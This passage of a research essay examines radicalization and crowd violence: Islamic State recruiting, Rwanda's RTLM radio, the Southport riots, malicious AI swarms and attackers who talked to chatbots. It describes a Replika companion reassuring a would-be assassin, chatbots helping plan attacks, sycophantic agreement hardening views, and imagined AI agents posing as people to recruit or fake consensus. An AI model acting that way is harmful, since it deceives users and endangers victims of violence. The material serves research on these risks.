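The Islamic State changed its message when it needed a whole population to acquiesce, rather than a few foreigners to join. Phillips found that after the group took over a province, its local releases contained less ideological teaching and more about the benefits of its rule, which is closer to the majority model.

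Research on other audiences also finds small average effects. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What Are the Effects of Different Elements of Media on Radicalization Outcomes?*, pooled experiments that exposed people to various kinds of media, not only terrorist propaganda. On average, exposure increased radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly have been zero. Among people with aggressive personalities, the increase was slightly larger, at 0.13.

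They also pooled surveys and found almost no relationship between how much television people watched and radical attitudes. Exposure to radical content online was correlated with radical attitudes, at 0.24 for people who came across it and 0.22 for people who sought it out. For radical behavior, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 percent of the variation between people, and part of that modest link must come from people who were already extremists looking for extremist content.

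*Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization*, an earlier review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, covered a broader range of risk factors, with 1,302 estimates from 127 studies. Demographic factors such as age had the weakest relationships with radicalization. Experiences and attitudes had stronger ones, and psychological traits and risk factors for ordinary crime, such as low self-control, had stronger ones still. A recruiter who chose targets by demographics would therefore do little better than chance, but could find out much more by talking to people.

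### Which step AI makes cheaper

The Islamic State found it harder to translate material than to produce it. The group put out more than two official releases a day in 2015 and 2016. According to RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit*, a 2026 article by the Singapore researcher Kenneth Yeo, the Indonesian extremist Aman Abdurrahman built his reputation in prison by translating jihadist works from Arabic, and his translations inspired many Indonesians to pledge allegiance to the Islamic State. A man who attacked a Malaysian police station years later had also drawn on them, although other researchers have described that attack as a case of radicalization within a family. Software can now translate such works in minutes.

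Yeo considers the effort saved on conversation more important. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who had gone to Syria, attracted followers at home through Facebook and a Telegram group, where he was informal and claimed religious authority. He reportedly helped radicalize people involved in the June 2016 bombing of a bar near Kuala Lumpur. Yeo fears that AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with digital tools, could look for vulnerable people, approach them under false identities and keep talking to as many as they found.

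AI agents could match human recruiters while being less persuasive if more people were willing to talk than the humans could reach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has 50 recruiters, each of whom can keep up ten conversations at a time, and each conversation lasts three months. Together they can talk to 2,000 people a year. If one in a hundred of these acts, the group gets 20 attackers or emigrants. If 10,000 people were willing to talk, AI agents could talk to all of them and would match the human recruiters if one in 500 acted, a fifth of the human rate. But if only 2,000 people were willing to talk, the AI agents would have to be as persuasive as the humans to recruit as many.

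In Berger's account, the Islamic State needed several people to surround each target, and most of what the target saw was text. A few AI-run accounts could also fill those roles around the clock, and by agreeing with one another they might make a rare opinion seem normal. The five confederates who overturned a group's naming convention in Centola and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage.

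Writing convincing extremist text is no longer much of an obstacle for recruiters. According to the online magazine Inkstick, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found in 2020 that GPT-3 could write fake discussion threads in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum. The researchers thought such threads might help recruitment by simulating a whole community of believers. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2024) found that academics who study extremism had difficulty telling AI-written extremist texts from real ones.

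In a less controlled test in 2022, the software developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from a far-right section of the message board 4chan, then had it add tens of thousands of posts there. Baele notes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that users took a long time to understand why their board had suddenly become so busy. But they were strangers exchanging insults anonymously, and had much less reason to check who was writing than someone about to risk prison on a friend's advice.

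### Friends, relatives and the problem of trust

Friends and relatives did much of the Islamic State's recruiting. *ISIS in the West* (2015), a report by the research institute New America, studied 474 Westerners who had gone, or tried to go, to fight in Syria or Iraq. It found that more than a third had a family connection to jihad, and many of these had a relative in the same war. Other recruits had friends who had already gone.

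Recruits also came from a small number of places. In its 2015 report *Foreign Fighters*, the Soufan Group, a security consultancy, counted at least eight from Lisleby, a Norwegian neighborhood of about 6,000 people. About 80 came from Norway as a whole, which had more than five million people. Lisleby's rate was more than 80 times the national one, although every Norwegian with an internet connection could see the same propaganda. The most likely explanation is that recruits followed their friends, though local poverty or a single persuasive person may also have contributed.

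The group relied on personal trust. Its registration forms, which leaked in 2016, included a question about who had recommended each arriving recruit. Berger found that supporters were suspicious of unknown accounts that asked for private contact too quickly. He also found that in-person recruitment mattered more the closer people lived to territory the group was fighting over, and was more common in Europe than in the United States.

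These facts are a serious objection to the idea that recruiters' time was the only bottleneck. When a recruit followed his brother to Syria, chatbots would not have made the brother more persuasive. Easily made fakes could also make recruitment harder. Once sympathizers know that any friendly stranger might be a chatbot or working for the police, they may trust only people they have met.

The objection is weaker for attacks at home. Most of the evidence on friends and relatives concerns people who traveled, and travelers needed someone to vouch for them, give them directions and take them in. Someone who attacks at home with a knife or a car doesn't need that help. The caliphate no longer exists, so a group that recruits online today has more reason to encourage attacks at home. An AI recruiter would therefore probably be worse than a human at building an organization, but closer to a human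 at encouraging isolated people. Isolated attackers usually kill fewer people than organized teams, though some have killed dozens.

Even a good AI recruiter would have to reach people. The GWU Program on Extremism found that most English-language accounts sympathetic to the Islamic State lasted fewer than 50 days, because Twitter kept removing them and supporters moved to encrypted apps. An AI can replace lost accounts more easily than a person can, but each time it has to win back the people it was talking to.

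### What groups have done with AI so far

In August 2023, a pro-Islamic State media outlet appeared to use AI to transcribe and translate the announcement of a new leader. Supporters have since produced news broadcasts in several languages with AI-generated presenters. Al-Qaeda has circulated AI-made posters. Far-right 4chan users adapted a version of Llama into an antisemitic chatbot. Most of these uses make propaganda faster or cheaper to produce and don't replace a recruiter.

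Observers agree that extremists' use of AI is still modest. Baele calls it "sporadic and disjointed". *Ethical Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the OSCE, a European security organization, describes attempts to build extremist chatbots as relatively unsophisticated and says that other tools remain critical to terrorists' use of the internet. Yeo (2026) found no evidence that any group had organized the use of chatbots to radicalize people.

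The lack of evidence is reassuring about mass campaigns, which platforms and researchers would probably notice. It is less reassuring about recruitment, which mostly takes place in private. In 2015, investigators learned what recruiters had said mainly after someone was arrested or carried out an attack. If a group were using AI agents to talk to a few hundred sympathizers on encrypted apps, the public would probably first learn of it from a court case.

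## Crowds set off by radio and rumor in Rwanda in 1994 and England in 2024

The Islamic State's recruiters worked on sympathizers one at a time, mostly in private. A radio broadcast or a viral post reaches many people at once, and each knows that others are receiving it too. That knowledge could matter a great deal if Granovetter was right that people join a crowd when they think enough others have joined. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the English riots of 2024, public messages reached large audiences and a minority turned violent.

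### Hills as a natural experiment

In 1994 about one in ten Rwandans was Tutsi, and most of the rest were Hutu. On April 6, attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took over the government within days, and by late July soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi.

The year before, Hutu hardliners had set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which mixed popular music and gossip with propaganda and soon became the country's favorite station. After the president's death, its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi. They also made clear that the new government would not punish people who killed Tutsi or took their property, and that Hutu who refused to help would count as accomplices of the enemy.

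RTLM's founders may have put its transmitters where they expected the most support, so simply comparing places that could hear the station with places that couldn't would be misleading. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. RTLM had one transmitter on a high mountain in the northwest and a weaker one in Kigali, the capital. Whether a village received the signal depended partly on whether a hill happened to block it. He used radio engineering software to predict reception for every 90-meter square of the country. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception were close to random.

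He measured violence by how many people local courts later prosecuted in each village. The courts charged about 77,000 people with organized violence, most of them militia members, and also charged about 433,000 other civilians. The accused were a minority in a country of roughly seven million people, including children, but too large a group to call a fringe.

The courts prosecuted between 62 and 69 percent more people in villages with full RTLM reception than in villages with none. Most villages had little or no reception, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants in the genocide to the station, or 10 percent of the total. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, an assumption he calls speculative, the broadcasts caused about 50,000 deaths.

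Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since more witnesses may have survived in some villages than in others. He checked the result against a household survey, in which mothers in villages with better reception reported more deaths among their children. The state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, was much less extreme, and its reception had no detectable effect on violence, so access to a radio signal alone does not explain the result.

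### Spillovers and thresholds

Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbors within about 10 kilometers could hear the station. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 6,000 people joined militia violence because of reception in their own villages and another 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages. A listener in a nearby village had only about a fifth of the effect of one in the village itself, but roughly 20 times as many people lived nearby.

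If these spillovers were a cascade, each participant drew in about 0.7 others on average, which turned 6,000 people into 22,000. Such a cascade more than triples the harm before it dies out by itself. In Granovetter's crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, by contrast, one person's action draws in everybody.

Yanagizawa-Drott, who cites Granovetter's model, found another sign of thresholds. Better radio coverage did not increase militia violence where few villagers could listen, but participation in the violence jumped once a large share could. That would make sense if militia members needed to know that enough people around them had heard the same call. The margins of error are wide, though, so participation may have risen more smoothly.

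Violence by other civilians, who made up 85 percent of those prosecuted, shows no such pattern. The broadcasts raised it by a smaller proportion, and it did not detectably spread to neighboring villages. Where Tutsi were a larger share of the population, the broadcasts had less effect on these civilians, possibly because attacking a larger group seemed riskier. The effect on militia members did not shrink in the same way. The threshold model therefore fits organized groups better than neighbors who attacked neighbors. The broadcasts also had about half the effect in communes where the share of household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, perhaps because more people there could read the independent newspapers.

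### What the killers said

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove the genocide. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. He reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that about 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person. Typically, a core of local leaders and violent young men went from house to house, or through markets and bars, gathering other men.

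Timing also counts against a large effect. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts that survive date from mid-May onwards. But Straus had transcripts of only 34 broadcasts, and just four definitely came from the worst month. The international tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten occasions when attacks followed the naming of a person or place on air. Even 20 times as many such attacks would account for only a tiny part of the violence.

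These findings are good evidence against the claim that RTLM was the main cause of the genocide, but weaker evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which attributes only a tenth of participation to the station. About 15 percent of Straus's respondents said that radio did lead them to take part, and a man recruited by a neighbor who had been listening could truthfully say that radio did not. Respondents who blamed the radio were also more likely to have led attacks, though they may have listened because they already hated Tutsi. Both studies are consistent with radio mainly influencing a small core of people who then recruited others.

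Danning's later reanalysis, *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), challenges the measurement of who was listening. He points out that Africans in comparable rural areas carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets, so reception in a person's home village may be a poor guide to what that person heard. He repeats a story, collected by the researcher Darryl Li, of a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people the news.

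Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence in villages not used to fit the statistical model. The model identified the more violent of two random villages 64.4 percent of the time with reception included and 64.5 percent without it. He also cites Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who found no link between radio coverage and killing when she compared whole communes.

The prediction test is demanding, because something that caused a tenth of the violence could still add little to a forecast. Random errors in measuring who was listening would also usually make an effect look smaller than it was. Danning's objection, which matters more for thresholds, is that courts prosecuted people where the crime took place, so militia members who crossed into the next village to hunt for victims would count as participants there. Yanagizawa-Drott quotes killers who described reinforcements arriving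 in vehicles. Some of the 16,000 people in the spillover estimate may therefore have been traveling militia members whom nobody in the second village had recruited.

It is also unclear how RTLM affected its listeners. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2012 version of *Propaganda and Conflict* included a model in which a broadcast raises participation by helping people coordinate, in addition to any effect its content has on them. A man listening to RTLM learned that his neighbors had probably heard the same call, that officials approved, and that joining was safer than refusing. He could act on this without hating Tutsi any more than he already did. Straus similarly concludes that the station signaled who had power and narrowed the choices people thought they had. The perpetrators he interviewed most often described pressure, fear, obedience, revenge and looting. The village data cannot separate coordination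 from a change in attitudes, but given the interviews, coordination better explains most of the radio's effect.

### A false name after Southport

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, in northwest England, and killed three girls. The police arrested him, but the law restricted the release of his name because of his age. About two hours after the attack, a post on X called him a "Muslim immigrant" and received 3.8 million views. Three hours later, another post gave him the false name "Ali-Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker whom the intelligence services were watching. It received about 27 million views within a day. These figures come from the Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), as reported in Talk With Rattan's *UK laws are not fit for social media age* (2025). The suspect was born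 in Cardiff.

The name spread on X, TikTok and Facebook. In *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, Manzi and Rose (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue blame both influential people with large followings and the platforms, which were slow to act. Some of those who repeat such claims may not care about politics. Another UK parliamentary committee found that online advertising rewards people for making whatever performs well on social media, and gave the 2024 unrest as an example.

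The police said around midday on July 30 that the name was wrong. By then, far-right networks were calling people to a protest on St Luke's Road, which is next to the scene of the attack and is where Southport's mosque stands, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *From rumours to riots*. The false name had given angry people someone to blame, and from the call to protest they also learned where others would be. The first riot broke out that evening, after a vigil for the girls.

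Over the next week, disorder spread to more than two dozen towns and cities in England and to Northern Ireland. Rioters set fire to a library in Liverpool and to a Rotherham hotel with asylum seekers inside. They injured more than 300 police officers, according to Gulf News' *Watchdog flags UK police failures over anti-immigration riots*. By May 2025 the police had made 1,840 arrests and prosecutors had charged 1,103 people, according to *Policing Took Action* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council.

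In polls that August, fewer than one in ten people supported the violence, although many more sympathized with peaceful protests. Even 5 percent of British adults would be about 2.7 million people, or roughly 1,500 for each person arrested. Not every rioter was caught, but the share of supporters who took part was as small as it was among Islamic State sympathizers.

### Why the correction did not stop the riots

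Nearly all of the rioting took place after the police had denied the false name, and a judge allowed the press to publish the real one on August 1. Rioters in later days could still have missed the correction or refused to believe it, but by then they could also watch footage of other people rioting and, in some places, of police struggling to cope. In the crowd with one fake participant, exposing the fake came too late once real people had joined, and something similar may have happened here.

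HMICFRS, England's main police inspectorate, found no conclusive evidence that any specific group planned and coordinated the disorder. Its report, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, is based on more than 210 interviews. Most of those who took part lived locally, and disaffected individuals and influencers did more than extremist groups to incite them. The inspectors thought the violence was mainly unrelated to ideology or political views. These findings fit a crowd in which people with moderate thresholds followed others into the street better than they fit a movement of committed extremists.

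The riots could also have been many separate reactions to one shocking crime. Their spread over several days suggests that people were influencing one another, since separate reactions should have peaked on the first or second night. But the worst violence came on the first weekend of August, when more people were off work, and it would have peaked then under either explanation.

The riots ended when few would-be rioters answered a call to gather on the evening of August 7. People had circulated a list of more than 30 supposed targets, many of them immigration lawyers' offices, but thousands of counter-protesters filled the streets in several cities. Anyone who would join only after seeing a sympathetic crowd found a hostile one. Courts were also already handing down sentences, which made prison seem more likely. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, said that the sentences had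 "undoubtedly" deterred people, but he offered no measurement, and the evidence cannot separate their effect from that of the counter-protesters.

### What AI contributed in England

People shared AI-generated images during the riots, including one of men in traditional Muslim dress chasing a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt outside Parliament. Others used AI to make anti-immigrant songs about Southport. People who could neither draw nor sing could make such material for almost no money, and it turned a local crime into a symbol within hours.

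Nobody has shown that the AI-made content brought anyone onto the street in England. The false name reached far more people, and it was a few typed words that anyone could have written without AI. The inspectors concluded that the speed and volume of online content helped the disorder spread, but they did not separate AI-made content from the rest. Hills in Rwanda happened to block the radio signal in some places, but no comparable group of English towns missed the posts by chance, so researchers cannot estimate how many people would have rioted without the false name.

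| | Rwanda, 1994 | England, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Calls to kill Tutsi from a station close to the government | A false name, then calls to gather |
| What it suggested about other people | Officials and militias were killing, and expected others to join | Angry people would be at a given place |
| Expected punishment | None for killing, but a real threat for refusing | Arrest, and prison sentences within days |
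| How people joined | Mostly through recruiters they met in person | Mostly locally, after posts and footage |
| People prosecuted or arrested | About 510,000 | 1,840 by May 2025 |
| Evidence that the message caused violence | A comparison of villages, which other researchers dispute | The order of events and official inquiries |

The largest difference between the two cases is the role of the state. In Rwanda the people who controlled the army wanted civilians to join in the killing, whereas British courts were jailing rioters within days. A broadcast that lowers people's thresholds for joining violence will probably produce a short riot where the police still work, but it could do far more where the government approves of the violence. It would therefore be a mistake to use Rwanda's numbers to predict what social media could do in Britain.

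In both cases, the messages worked largely by changing what people expected others to do. RTLM's audience already lived with anti-Tutsi propaganda, which the state had taught in schools, and many English rioters probably disliked immigration before anyone invented the name Ali-Al-Shakati. The broadcasts and the calls to gather gave such people reason to think they would not be acting alone. This reading is plausible, but no study measured what participants expected before they set out.

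### What an AI swarm could add

Someone who wants to make others seem ready to act usually needs real supporters or time to invent them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI to remove this limit. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that remember past exchanges, vary what they write while pursuing a shared goal, and adjust to people's reactions in real time. Such a swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

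Older networks of fake accounts could be spotted because they posted the same words at the same time. AI agents in a swarm could use local slang, post at irregular hours and argue with each other over details. They could map who talks to whom, join communities that look receptive and stay for months. They could try out many versions of a message and pass on the ones that worked.

Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". People often judge a claim by how many others accept it, so a reader may take it as strong evidence when members of a football forum, a parents' group and a church page all seem to have reached the same view independently. If one operator wrote all the posts, however, they should count as one opinion.

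For violence, the more worrying use is to make turnout look certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a local chat group has 60 real members. Five will go to an illegal march regardless, and 35 will go if they expect at least 30 others. Without fake accounts, only the five say they are going, so only five go. If 30 AI-run accounts say they are on their way, the 35 expect enough others to be there and go too. Forty real people arrive, and each finds 39 others there, so the march can continue without the fake accounts.

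If only 20 members had been willing to go on those terms, 25 people would have arrived. Each would have found 24 others instead of the 30 or more they wanted, and many might have gone home. People in a street can check false promises about turnout by counting who is there, but online harassment has no such check. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI personas could abuse a journalist or politician until the victim withdraws from public life, and real people who joined in would never learn how few of the others were real.

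A swarm could also promise safety, for instance by having a few accounts post that there are no police around. RTLM could offer its listeners real protection because the government backed it. A swarm can only create the appearance of safety, and people would stop believing it as soon as police began making arrests, as they did in England.

### Which parts have happened

Much of this is a forecast. By 2025, Schroeder and colleagues could point to deepfakes in several countries' 2024 election campaigns and to pro-Russian websites that seemed to be written mainly for the software that collects AI training data, but they had no example of a swarm pushing a community into action. They describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts, how advertising pays and how well companies moderate. They also mention trends that could make swarms less effective, such as people's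 growing distrust of content they can't verify and the move to smaller groups.

Known covert operations have a weak record. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's Twitter operation around the 2016 US election had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and the AI-assisted operations that OpenAI first reported did not spread widely. But the majority model concerns opinions and turnout, and an operation that changed neither could still have brought a few people to one street corner.

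In May 2016, Russian operators posing on Facebook as Texas nationalists and as American Muslims called two opposing rallies outside an Islamic center in Houston at the same hour, and real people came to both. The crowds were small and the police kept them apart. Still, the operators did this from another continent and without AI, which suggests that writing the posts was not the hard part. AI would make it easier to call hundreds of such rallies, which would raise the odds that one of them turned violent.

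In a study of Mali and Ethiopia, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear sign yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from the simpler cases of people using AI to write propaganda and people running networks of invented characters. They expect mixed operations to come first, with human organizers supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms while AI translates and keeps the characters active.

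They chose Mali and Ethiopia because both countries have armed conflicts, restricted media and bitterly divided online politics. In Mali many domestic and foreign groups compete to be heard, while Ethiopia's government is better able to organize online campaigns itself. An AI-assisted operation could serve either an insurgent or a state, and the Rwandan case suggests that one serving a state is more dangerous.

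Limited internet access restricts how many people a swarm can reach directly. In 2025 only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 percent worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people who are online include journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, who pass on what they read. A rumor started by an AI account could reach a village through a talk show or a neighbor, much as RTLM's broadcasts did through the man on the shop roof. The listeners would have no account to inspect and would not see a platform's warning label.

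## Attackers who talked to chatbots, from Windsor Castle to 2026

Radio broadcasts and swarms of fake accounts can lead people to think that others are about to act. Someone who plans an attack alone and confides only in a chatbot has no crowd to follow, so Granovetter's model explains little about them. The fringe formula still applies. A chatbot might raise p, the chance that a person near action goes ahead, by strengthening their motive, and it might raise h, the harm they can do, by helping with the plan. Most known cases are evidence about planning, and the best evidence about motive comes from a case that predates ChatGPT.

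### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

On the morning of December 25, 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offense under the Treason Act 1842, to carrying an offensive weapon and to making threats to kill.

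Earlier that month Chail had joined Replika, an app where people create and chat with an AI companion. He called his companion Sarai. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, they exchanged more than 5,000 messages before his arrest, over 200 a day. The judge set out the order of events in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

| Date in 2021 | Event |
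|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan and applies for police and military jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family |
| September | He searches online for the royal family's Christmas arrangements |
| November 9 | He buys the crossbow |
| December 2 | He joins Replika |
| December 5 | He tells the chatbot that he is an assassin and asks whether it still loves him |
| December 11 | He says he will probably die, and it replies that his purpose is to live |
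| December 17 | He says he believes his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| December 21 | He records a video announcing the assassination |
| December 22 | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassures him that this would be all right. He books a train to Windsor |
| December 24 | He says he will die the next day. It replies that it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

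Chail had had his plan for about nine months and the weapon for three weeks when he joined Replika. His motive and the fantasy he mixed with it did not come from the chatbot either. He said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops shot hundreds of unarmed Indians, and he imagined himself as a Sith, one of the villains in Star Wars, called Darth Chailus.

It may still have strengthened his resolve. Three psychiatrists gave evidence about his state of mind. Dr. Brown and Dr. Hafferty, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, thought he had become psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was a lonely and naive young man who could tell fantasy from fact. Blackwood pointed out that Chail had asked the chatbot whether it loved him only because of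 its programming. But Brown and Blackwood both thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by December 25 and had become ill no earlier than September. He found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and was not caused by it, and that the psychosis then centered on what already preoccupied Chail. By the end, Chail believed that he was talking to an angel through the app and would join her after death. He had heard a female voice since childhood and believed that the voice and the chatbot were the same person. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor, which is the clearest sign in the case that the chatbot affected his motive. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital.

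The chatbot may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. That account is somewhat generous to him, since an officer had already spotted him and drawn a Taser. The same program had discouraged his death on some days and reassured him about the attack on others, depending largely on what he had just written. A friend who knew the plan would probably have been more consistent, and might have called the police. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. About thirty other people learned of the plan from the video he sent four minutes before he surrendered.

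Kruglanski and colleagues attributed radicalization to needs, narratives and networks, and Chail had all three if a chatbot can count as a network. His attempts to join the armed forces had failed, his twin sister had left for university and his grandmother had died. The massacre and the Star Wars story gave him a way to matter. He got approval from an app and from voices in his head, as Islamic State recruits did from a circle of supporters.

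### Twelve plots and what the count leaves out

The best collection of recent cases is *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), in which Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague analyze twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. They had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. They examined whether AI played a part in preparing violence and set aside the much larger number of militants who use it to make or spread propaganda.

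A collection chosen this way can't show how often chatbots influenced attackers' motives. It includes a man who had made up his mind years earlier and used a chatbot as a search engine. It would omit a man who talked to a chatbot about his grievances every night for a year and then attacked strangers with a knife, because he never asked the chatbot for help. The incident tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, has the same limitation. The nonprofit's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts over 30 publicly known cases in which an AI tool gave practical help with terrorism, extremism or mass violence. Together the cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the tracker doesn't show how many of those people would have died without AI.

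For several years extremist groups used AI mainly for propaganda, according to the German broadcaster DW. It quotes analysts at the publication Militant Wire who describe a "notable rise" during 2025 in attackers who used AI to plan and prepare.

The individual cases vary a great deal in how solid the evidence is.

| Case | Reported role of the chatbot | Who says so | Motive or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
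| Las Vegas, January 2025: a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck | He used ChatGPT to research the attack | Investigators, from his logs | Planning |
| Finland, May 2025: a 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates | He spent months refining a manifesto and a plan | Researchers on extremism | Planning, and perhaps motive |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026: a mass shooting | ChatGPT assisted the shooter | A victim's family, in a lawsuit | Disputed territory, see below |
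| Montreal, August 2026: police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack | He used AI in potential planning | Police allegation | Planning |
| Miami airport, lawsuit filed in March 2026: an armed man waited for a truck | Gemini became the object of his delusion | His father, in a lawsuit | Motive, if true |

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes the Las Vegas and Finnish cases. The Finnish boy's manifesto is the more interesting detail because a manifesto, unlike a plan, argues that the violence is justified. Someone who revises one with a chatbot for months is also rehearsing his reasons. The summary doesn't show whether the rehearsal made the boy more certain or whether he was certain from the start and wanted better prose.

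The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18. The family of a critically wounded child has sued OpenAI over what it claims ChatGPT provided to the shooter. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* (dpsorg) also describes the alleged use of ChatGPT and adds that the police were never told of it, which bears on whether companies should have a duty to report dangerous users. The lawsuit gives one side's account, and it concerns what ChatGPT did for someone who had their own reason to ask. Even if the family proves every claim about assistance, that would not show where the motive came from.

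The Miami case is the only one of the five in which the alleged motive came from the conversation with the chatbot. Ingram's *the handler was the app* retells the father's claims. Two months earlier, his son was using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for shopping lists and travel plans while going through a divorce. He came to believe that Gemini was conscious, in love with him and held captive by federal agents, and that a truck was bringing it a robot body. He went to a site near the airport, armed and in tactical gear, to intercept the truck and, the father claims, to stage an accident that would kill any witnesses. No truck came, and he died by suicide three days later.

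These are allegations, and a chat log that a grieving family selects for a lawsuit may leave out a lot. But if the account is roughly right, the man had no cause or ideology before he started talking to the chatbot, and within weeks he was willing to kill strangers. McCauley and Moskalenko's opinion pyramid doesn't apply to him, because he never held a political view about violence. Like Chail, he seems to have been losing contact with reality, and he thought the program loved him.

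### How a conversation could push someone towards violence

Chail sought out Sarai. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion failed partly because few conversations gave the chatbot an opening to make its argument. That obstacle disappears when the user raises the subject himself. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), draws the same contrast with social media, where the usual concern is what extremist content people see and which other users they meet. In a chatbot conversation, the user can test ideas and share grievances in private for as long as he likes.

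Chatbots tend to affirm their users, even at the expense of the truth. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training, because developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A July 2026 article from GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, applies this to extremism. In its account, the chatbot validates a user's complaints, and when he blames a group of people, it carries on without asking whether the blame is out of proportion.

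Isolation makes the chatbot's agreement matter more. The same article argues that so few people with radical opinions ever act partly because family, friends and colleagues argue with them or look worried. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. McCauley and Moskalenko's figure of 99 percent shows that few act, but not why. Friends also recruited many of the Islamic State's foreign fighters, so a man who talks to a chatbot instead of his friends may be avoiding bad influences as well as good ones.

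People also become attached to chatbots. In 1966, computer scientists at MIT noticed that users of a simple chatbot called ELIZA talked about it as though it were sentient. An earlier ICCT article predicts that this "ELIZA effect" will become harder to escape as AI companions grow more humanlike. According to the article, a program that accidentally speeds up a vulnerable person's radicalization is a likelier threat than AI-made propaganda.

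The last factor is repetition. The effect of a single persuasive conversation fades, but not if someone returns every evening to have another. Repetition didn't help in the eight-week trial, but that trial used passing mentions, which are very different from exchanging 200 messages a day with a companion chatbot.

A chatbot can radicalize someone without anyone intending it. Jonathan Hall worried partly about chatbots that extremists would build to radicalize people, and he saw the popularity of sex chatbots as a warning, according to another article from GNET. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes the other possibility, in which a chatbot works as a mirror and people radicalize themselves by talking to it. Replika fits Allen's description much better than Hall's. Extremists would also have to find users for a chatbot they built, whereas general-purpose chatbots already have them.

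*Lone-Actor Terrorism in the Age of Relational Machines* fits these effects into a sequence in which the lone attacker moves from personal grievance to an ideology that explains it, then to identifying with an extremist group, and finally to seeing violence as necessary. A companion chatbot could plausibly move the attacker along at each stage. But as with Moghaddam's staircase, there is little evidence that one stage leads to the next. Chail had also reached the last stage before he downloaded the app.

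### Whether agreement makes views more extreme

Experiments can test the middle step of this account, in which agreement hardens an opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a chatbot that validated people's existing views left them with more extreme views and more certain of them, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect.

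People also preferred the agreeable chatbot and chose it when they could. They thought it was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The people who most need to hear an objection are therefore likely to switch to a chatbot that doesn't raise one.

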